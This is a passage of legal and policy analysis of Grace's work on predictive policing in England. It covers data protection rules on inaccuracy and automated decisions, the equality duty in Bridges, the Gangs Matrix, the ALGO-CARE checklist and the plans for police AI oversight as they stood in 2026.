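Section 205 of the Act is a further obstacle because it defines inaccurate data as data that are "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Grace quotes only "incorrect or misleading" in 2021. He gives the full definition in a 2023 footnote but does not discuss the restriction to matters of fact. "This man has four convictions" is a statement of fact, but "This man is likely to reoffend" is a forecast, which does not become false if he stays out of trouble. The Act also requires forces to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on "personal assessments", so Parliament expected the police to hold both. If section 47(3) covered forecasts, any offender could block a probation officer's professional judgment by disputing it, which a court would be reluctant to accept.

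A narrower version of the argument could work. A person can contest the facts a score depends on, such as their age and record. The score may also imply a fact about the tool. If officers understand "high risk" to mean that most people with that label reoffend, when in testing only a third did, the label is factually misleading, and the force could check and correct it. This would push forces to state how reliable their predictions are, though it would not remove predictions from policing.

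Grace is less convincing when he argues from the same definition that a tool tuned for specificity is usually less misleading than one tuned for sensitivity. A tool tuned for specificity misses more dangerous people, and calling them low risk also misleads officers.

### Automated decisions and impact assessments

Sections 49 and 50 of the 2018 Act, as Parliament passed them, dealt with decisions that a computer makes alone. Section 49 banned the police from taking significant decisions this way unless the law required or authorised them. Under section 50, a force that took such a decision had to tell the person, who then had a month to ask for a reconsideration or a new decision by a human. Grace rightly called these safeguards weak, because many people would never ask, and an officer who could still see the computer's score might make the same decision again. He therefore suggested combining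 section 50 with a restriction under section 47, so that the officer would have to decide without the score. A force could also avoid both sections by involving an officer from the start.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced sections 49 and 50 of the Data Protection Act 2018 with sections 50A to 50D. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Claimants can therefore argue that a decision was solely automated if an officer simply approved whatever the tool recommended. This is the closest Parliament has come to addressing Grace's worry about automation bias.

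In other respects the 2025 Act is looser. It drops the general ban and keeps a restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or biometrics. People gain rights to make representations and to contest a decision, but a force can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a human reconsiders the decision soon afterwards. The main remedy is still reconsideration by an officer, who may reach the same decision.

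Section 64 has proved more useful in court. It requires a force to assess the impact of any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Grace thought these assessments could be "procedurally crucial", because a thorough one would gather evidence on whether a tool had come to dictate officers' decisions. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached section 64. The force had wrongly assumed in its assessment that it was complying with Article 8, so it had not properly dealt with the risks. Bridges lost his other data protection argument, about the policy document that the Act requires for sensitive processing.

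### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It governs how a body makes decisions and does not guarantee an equal result. In 2019 Grace thought the duty might be "at least as useful" as human rights law against a biased algorithm, and by 2023 he thought the Equality Act might be the most powerful framework of all.

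In *Bridges*, the lower court sided with the police on equality because they had no particular reason in 2017 to suspect the software of bias and an officer checked every match. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Counsel's *The algorithm of injustice* explains that the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, although expert evidence suggested that such software could have it. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty.

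The public sector equality duty avoids several of the problems that weaken Grace's common law grounds. In *Bridges*, the claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. He also did not have to show that anyone had warned the force, as a claimant relying on *Tameside* probably would. An officer checked each match, but this did not satisfy the duty, whereas in *Loomis* the court allowed the sentencing tool because the judge kept discretion. Trade secrecy counted against the force, although it had also defeated Loomis's challenge.

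Grace had two further reasons for relying on equality law. In August 2020 the Home Office withdrew software for sorting visa applications after the campaign group Foxglove helped to bring a legal challenge under the Equality Act. The software used nationality to flag applications, and past refusals made future ones more likely. The challenge succeeded in practice, although no judge had ruled on it. Grace was also writing while ministers were reviewing the Human Rights Act, so equality law looked like the safer foundation.

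The duty is limited because a force can comply by doing the required research. The Metropolitan Police now relies on tests that the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023. In a commentary on the 2026 judgment, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues report that the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in performance by race or gender at the match threshold of 0.6, but did find racial bias at lower thresholds. They object that results from a test environment don't establish how the system performs on the street, and that the police delete each watchlist after use, which makes independent checking difficult.

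Testing the software also can't show whether the cameras are in the right places. If the police choose hotspots partly from crime records, and those records reflect where officers have been most active, the cameras could scan minority neighbourhoods more often. That would be data inequality even if the software's matching had no racial bias.

Thompson and Carlo raised that concern but did not bring a claim under the equality duty, which Page calls a missed opportunity. According to the High Court's official summary of the ruling, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges accepted that a policy authorising discriminatory decisions could be unlawful, but the arguments and evidence did not persuade them that this one was. Grace's preferred route, a claim under the equality duty, has succeeded once in the Court of Appeal, but nobody has properly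 tried it against a force that had tested its software.

### The Gangs Matrix

Nearly all these laws applied to the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, although it was a list that used no machine learning. According to Grace, people graded red for gang-related offending could expect police attention every day, those graded amber somewhat less, and those graded green mostly offers of "diversion or engagement". In September 2018, 4% were red, 31% amber and 65% green. In the year to May 2018, 82.3% of those listed were from Black, Asian and minority ethnic groups, which made up about 40% of London's population at the 2011 census.

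The 82.3% figure doesn't prove discrimination, because exposure to serious violence is also uneven in London, but the equality duty obliges a force to investigate figures like this. The 65% figure raises the separate question of why the police kept so many people they rated as low risk on the list. Some had never had a harm score.

In November 2018 the ICO issued an enforcement notice after finding breaches of the Data Protection Act 1998, which had been in force for most of the time the Matrix had operated. Grace reports that the ICO also thought a breach of the equality duty was likely. The ICO later fined the London Borough of Newham £145,000 for sharing an unredacted version of the Matrix with partner organisations. Gang members had obtained details of more than 200 people through Snapchat. Some of those people later became victims of gang violence, but this does not prove that the leak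 caused the attacks.

Grace argues that people with no real risk score were "patently not gang members", and that the force should arguably have deleted their profiles at once under the accuracy rules in the 2018 Act. His conclusion is stronger than his reasoning, because the score measured harm rather than membership, and one purpose of the Matrix was to protect people who might become victims. Section 47(3) also leads to restriction rather than deletion. Section 47(1) would have supported his conclusion better, because it requires a force to erase data held in breach of the data protection principles, which include keeping data no longer than necessary. That duty applies whether or not the person asks, so it protects people who don't know they are on a list.

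A legal challenge led to the end of the Matrix. Awate Suleiman, a musician and writer, and the campaign group Unjust UK brought the case with Liberty's help, and the Metropolitan Police settled in November 2022, before the court gave judgment. The force admitted that its operation of the Matrix had breached the right to private life and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people from it. It stopped using the Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment.

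The outcome supports the conclusion Grace had drawn from *Catt* about keeping low-risk people on file, but it fits less well with his later preference for equality law. The claimants had also alleged race discrimination, and the force accepted that Black people were disproportionately represented on the list, but the breach it admitted was of Article 8.

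## The safeguards Grace proposed and what came of them

The police had used the Gangs Matrix for years before the claim against it reached court. Grace has also proposed safeguards that would apply earlier, starting with a voluntary checklist in 2018. By 2023 he wanted binding codes that courts could enforce.

### From a checklist to binding codes

Grace wrote the checklist, ALGO-CARE, with Marion Oswald and two others as part of their study of Durham's HART tool. They intended it for forces that develop or buy predictive software, and each letter stands for a condition. The tool should be advisory, so that an officer still makes the decision. It should be lawful, which includes having a policing purpose that justifies any intrusion on privacy. "Granular" means the output is detailed enough for the decision it informs, and "ownership" means the force controls the intellectual property it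 needs to inspect and change the software. The tool should also be challengeable, so the force has to audit it and consider how people will learn that it was used in their case. It should be accurate, with error rates the force can justify, and its use should be responsible, meaning fair and in the public interest. It should be explainable, so that the force can describe how it weighs information about a person.

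The ALGO-CARE checklist covers much of the same ground as algorithmic impropriety. For example, a tool that really is advisory does not fetter an officer's discretion, and an explainable one is less opaque. But ALGO-CARE sets no thresholds, so it can't be used to judge whether Durham's two-to-one ratio of errors was acceptable. Forces also face no penalty for ignoring it.

In 2019 Grace favoured a single specialist regulator, understandably given how fragmented policing is. Grace and Bamford (2020), in *'AI Theory of Justice'*, name five national bodies with some influence over police policy, including the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), as well as nearly 50 separate forces.

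Grace's article with Roxanne Bamford, who worked at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, makes a philosophical case for transparency. It draws on John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race or wealth. Rawls thought they would give everyone the same basic liberties and accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off and everyone had a fair chance at the better positions.

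Grace and Bamford derive a right of challenge from the first principle. Anyone might turn out to be the person the police profile, so everyone would want an easy way to dispute a profile, which requires being able to see it. They conclude from the second principle that the police may train a tool on biased records only if they acknowledge and reduce the bias, and then use the tool to make justice more equal. Otherwise, the police should not use it. Grace and Bamford would put this into law by building on the public sector equality duty, bringing into force a dormant duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage, and making low income a protected characteristic. They want Parliament to legislate sector by sector because the risks in policing differ from those elsewhere.

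The argument is stronger for telling people about a profile than for publishing everything about a tool. Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might turn out to be a victim of violence, and might accept some secrecy if offenders could exploit the details. His second principle is even harder to apply because poor people are often victims of crime as well as targets of policing. A tool that placed a heavy burden on poor suspects could still benefit the worst-off overall, and Rawls's principles can't show whether it does without evidence of the tool's effects.

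Grace proposed the Predictive Policing (Technology) Bill at the end of his 2021 chapter. He objected that Parliament had never specifically authorised the police to use machine learning on their records. Forces relied on common law powers and general data protection law. Under the Bill, a force would need approval for a new tool or a new use of analytics, and would have to meet minimum standards of transparency to get it. Grace suggested that approval could come through the courts, on the model of surveillance warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

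Grace spends only about a paragraph on the Bill. He doesn't define the tools it would cover or set a test for approving them. He also doesn't say how long approval would last, whether a force would have to apply again after retraining a tool, or what would happen to tools already in use. The closest he comes to a transparency standard is a list by the barrister Timothy Pitt-Payne of what the Metropolitan Police should publish about the Gangs Matrix. The list includes the Matrix's purpose, the criteria for inclusion, the basis for scoring, the consequences of a score, how people are removed, and who shares the information. Parliament could adapt most of that for other tools.

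Surveillance warrants are an awkward model. Under the 2016 Act, a minister or senior official typically issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Commissioners are current or former senior judges, but they do not sit as a court. They apply the principles of judicial review, so Grace's process could bring back the same uncertainty about how those principles apply to algorithms. Warrants are also secret and temporary, whereas Grace wants an open process for tools that may score thousands of people for years. Product licensing would probably be a better model, with a regulator that tests a tool before approving it and can withdraw approval later.

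By 2023 Grace wanted a statutory code of practice for each main use of the technology: hotspot mapping, case triage, offender scoring (grouped with the mapping of criminal networks), and facial recognition. Separate codes make sense because these uses can harm different people. A hotspot map may lead to more stops and searches in one neighbourhood, while a triage tool may deny a victim an investigation. The codes would bind police forces and set transparency standards precise enough for a judge to enforce. Grace hoped this would encourage people to challenge the police more often. But he does not draft the standards, and elsewhere in the chapter he writes of a single code for predictive analytics.

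### What police forces did with ALGO-CARE

Most of the evidence for ALGO-CARE's influence comes from *Improving Fairness and Equality in the Use of Police Intelligence Records*, an impact statement about Grace's work that Sheffield Hallam University submitted to the Research Excellence Framework. This national assessment affects research funding, so the university had a strong incentive to present his influence favourably. Grace makes many of the same claims in his own publications, but these are not independent confirmation.

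According to the statement, the NPCC endorsed ALGO-CARE in 2018 as a model of best practice for self-regulation. Grace says the NPCC's Business Change Council made the endorsement that November. He then helped present the checklist to more than 20 police organisations by his count, or about 30 by the university's. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) included ALGO-CARE in the data analytics toolkit it launched for police forces in December 2020. The endorsement and the inclusion in the toolkit are the firmest evidence of uptake, because outside bodies made both decisions.

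Sheffield Hallam University counts nine forces that used the checklist: West Midlands, Essex, Durham, North Wales, West Yorkshire, Wiltshire, Lancashire, Avon and Somerset, and Kent. Grace says he learned about the last seven through freedom of information requests. The responses show what those forces reported, but not how carefully they applied the checklist.

Avon and Somerset, which has many predictive models, gives reason for doubt. Cardoso reports that the force said it had a dedicated ethics group to review its AI systems, but a records request in 2023 showed that the group had never met. The force said this was because no model had raised potential ethical issues. Yet its models used people's mental health records and housing status, and a police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must know about such work. Whether or not the force applied ALGO-CARE, it did not make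 its tools open to challenge.

Sheffield Hallam University also presents a 2018 recommendation by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee as a response to Grace's written evidence. The committee wanted the government to publish and maintain a list of "where algorithms with significant impacts are being used". Grace may well have helped to persuade the committee, but it was running a general inquiry into algorithms, and the university's statement does not show how much his evidence contributed.

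### The West Midlands offender tool

The West Midlands provides the most detailed example of ALGO-CARE in use. In 2017 the Alan Turing Institute and an independent police ethics panel reviewed plans for the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project based at West Midlands Police, and warned that it would profoundly change policing. The force and the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, then set up an ethics committee, which began work in 2019.

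Its first task was to consider the Data Lab's tool for picking out more than 8,000 "high harm" offenders from the force's records. Offender managers, the officers who supervise people after conviction, already scored offenders for risk. The force wanted a more rigorous method to help it decide where to concentrate its limited staff.

At its meeting in April 2019, the committee neither approved the tool nor rejected it outright. Grace and Bamford report that members first wanted to know what the tool was for, especially what officers would do to the people it flagged. The force spoke of "supportive interventions", which could mean many things. Members also worried about the risk of racial bias, the age of the records, and whether the model would learn from arrests.

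The force postponed its pilot and confirmed that it would profile only people with charges or convictions. It also applied the national rules on how long police may keep information. The Data Lab's lead scientist told Sheffield Hallam University that this removed "a large number of individuals" from the analysis, and credited Grace's questions about the age of the data. The clearest documented practical benefit of ALGO-CARE is that people with old records dropped out of a system that might have labelled them dangerous.

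By April 2020 the force had just begun a pilot in two small areas. The committee had required the force to consult the public and to study how the tool changed officers' decisions about offenders. The study could have given claimants evidence on automation bias that they would otherwise struggle to get, but Grace and Bamford wrote too early to report its results.

The committee applied similar scrutiny to research that was not meant to be predictive. The Data Lab had analysed rape investigations and found that the second-biggest factor in whether a case progressed, after the time the lead investigator spent on it, was whether police had obtained the complainant's phone data. Officers could easily treat this as a reason to demand more phones, so the committee sought assurances about how the force would act on the finding before it would advise going ahead.

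The committee can only advise. Grace explains that the chief constable may lawfully reject its recommendations, but that failing to consider them at all might be unlawful, as it could mean ignoring a relevant consideration. Grace contrasts this with San Francisco, where elected supervisors banned police use of facial recognition in 2019. English local authorities and police commissioners have no such power over a chief constable's choice of technology.

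The committee's work is also not an independent test of ALGO-CARE. Oswald, the checklist's lead author, chaired the committee, and Grace, who helped to write the checklist, became vice-chair in June 2019. They knew the checklist well and were probably better than most at applying it, but they were also judging their own work. The dates also complicate the university's account, since the committee first sent the tool back two months before Grace became vice-chair.

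Sheffield Hallam University goes further and says ALGO-CARE helped the National Data Analytics Solution recognise that another tool, which predicted serious gun or knife violence, was unreliable. The project abandoned its pilot. That was a good result, but any competent accuracy test might have led to it, and the university's statement doesn't show what the checklist added.

A committee of this kind also sees only the projects that a force brings to it. Cardoso reports that in 2025 West Midlands Police relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, when it banned fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in Birmingham. Officers had not properly checked Copilot's output. The force had one of the country's most active ethics committees, but officers can use a tool like Copilot without anyone proposing a project.

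### Who uses the phrase "algorithmic impropriety"

The phrase has been far less successful than the checklist. Babuta and Oswald cited Grace's article early on, in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a 2019 paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank. The citation is in a footnote on administrative law, beside the work of Oswald and Cobbe. The paper also discusses unfair procedure and the fettering of discretion, but doesn't use Grace's term. Even this citation came from people close to him, since Oswald was his co-author and Grace had commented on a draft.

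Grace's chapter on algorithmic impropriety appeared in the 2021 book *Predictive Policing and Artificial Intelligence*. Lincoln-Gordon (2025) reviewed the book for the College of Policing while coordinating the NPCC's work on AI. The review warmly recommends the book and singles out a chapter by Babuta and Oswald, but it doesn't mention Grace or his concept.

Grace has not promoted the phrase consistently either. He used it with Bamford in 2020, but his 2023 chapter is about "algorithmic justice". The university's impact statement, written to make the most of his influence, doesn't mention algorithmic impropriety and leaves the 2019 article off its list of his underlying research. These examples are not a full citation count, but they suggest that few people have adopted the phrase or criticised it at length. One likely reason is that lawyers can argue bias, fettering or a breach of the equality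 duty without a collective name for them, while a police force checking a new tool needs something like ALGO-CARE.

### The position in late 2026

Police and other criminal justice bodies now have many more tools to check. Northumbria University and its partners mapped 70 in the PROBabLE Futures project, of which 27 were live and about 34 were on trial. Cardoso's article for Liberty describes more than 70 as "in use", which is too high unless it includes trials. Commercial suppliers provided 52% of the 70 mapped tools, which makes ALGO-CARE's condition on ownership more important than it was when Durham developed HART with a university.

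The researchers also found that human review of AI outputs often existed "in name only". They warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy and miss its rare mistakes. If they are right, the first condition in ALGO-CARE, that a tool should be advisory, becomes harder to meet as tools become more accurate.

The police still have no general legal duty to publish which algorithms they use. In November 2021 the government introduced an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which gives public bodies a template for describing their tools in a central online collection. The standard partly answered the Commons committee's call for a list, but it was voluntary for the police. For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from commercial ones in early 2022.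 The interviewees generally supported transparency but worried about the administrative burden and about revealing police methods. The researchers concluded that the police could achieve transparency if they had the resources and suitable exemptions. But people who volunteer for such interviews may be keener on openness than their colleagues.

In 2023 every chief constable in England and Wales signed a covenant promising to use AI transparently and accountably. Cardoso says they have not kept that promise. The Northumbria researchers were still calling for mandatory transparency and public registers in 2026, so the central demand of Grace's later work has not been met.

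A new national body could make a register easier to run. The government announced the National Centre for AI in Policing (Police.AI) at the start of 2026. According to WiredGov's *Police.AI* (2026), it came with plans for a National Police Service that would bring police technology and procurement policy together. Liberty's *Predictive policing* says Police.AI will both scrutinise AI systems and help distribute them to the 43 forces. These two jobs conflict, because a body whose success depends on forces adopting AI has a reason to overlook problems with it. Liberty wants ministers to turn Police.AI into an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

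The government now plans a separate watchdog for facial recognition. On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, it announced that it intends to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and an oversight body that will take over the functions of several existing ones. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also promises a statutory code of practice and independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

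This resembles what Grace had asked for, with one main regulator and a binding code for a particular type of tool, though nothing in the announcement suggests that he influenced it. One important difference from his 2021 Bill is that the watchdog would apparently intervene after a force broke the rules, whereas Grace wanted forces to get approval first.

The plan may also do little about the tools that concerned Grace most. It covers biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", a phrase that does not obviously include scores based on someone's criminal record. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes a provision that would let Parliament add other technologies later. He also asks which safeguards will be in the Act itself and whether the watchdog will have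 enough money. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, had argued in June that forces should not have to wait for legislation each time they want to use a new technology. According to Cardoso's account of the speech, he said that criminals face no rules on data protection, governance or procurement. Cardoso agrees that a new Act for each tool would be impractical. Liberty proposes a single framework, enforced by a regulator, that covers new technology as it arrives. It would include compulsory testing before use, a record of how each system reached its decisions, and a right for anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to know about it and challenge it.

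Rowley is right about speed, but that is an argument against separate laws for each tool, which Liberty does not want. A general duty to test tools and disclose their use could apply to a new tool from its first day, without another vote in Parliament. His point about criminals is a stronger argument against disclosure, since a burglar could benefit from knowing exactly where a model will send patrols. Exempting that kind of detail would solve most of the problem, and the police would still have to say that the model exists.
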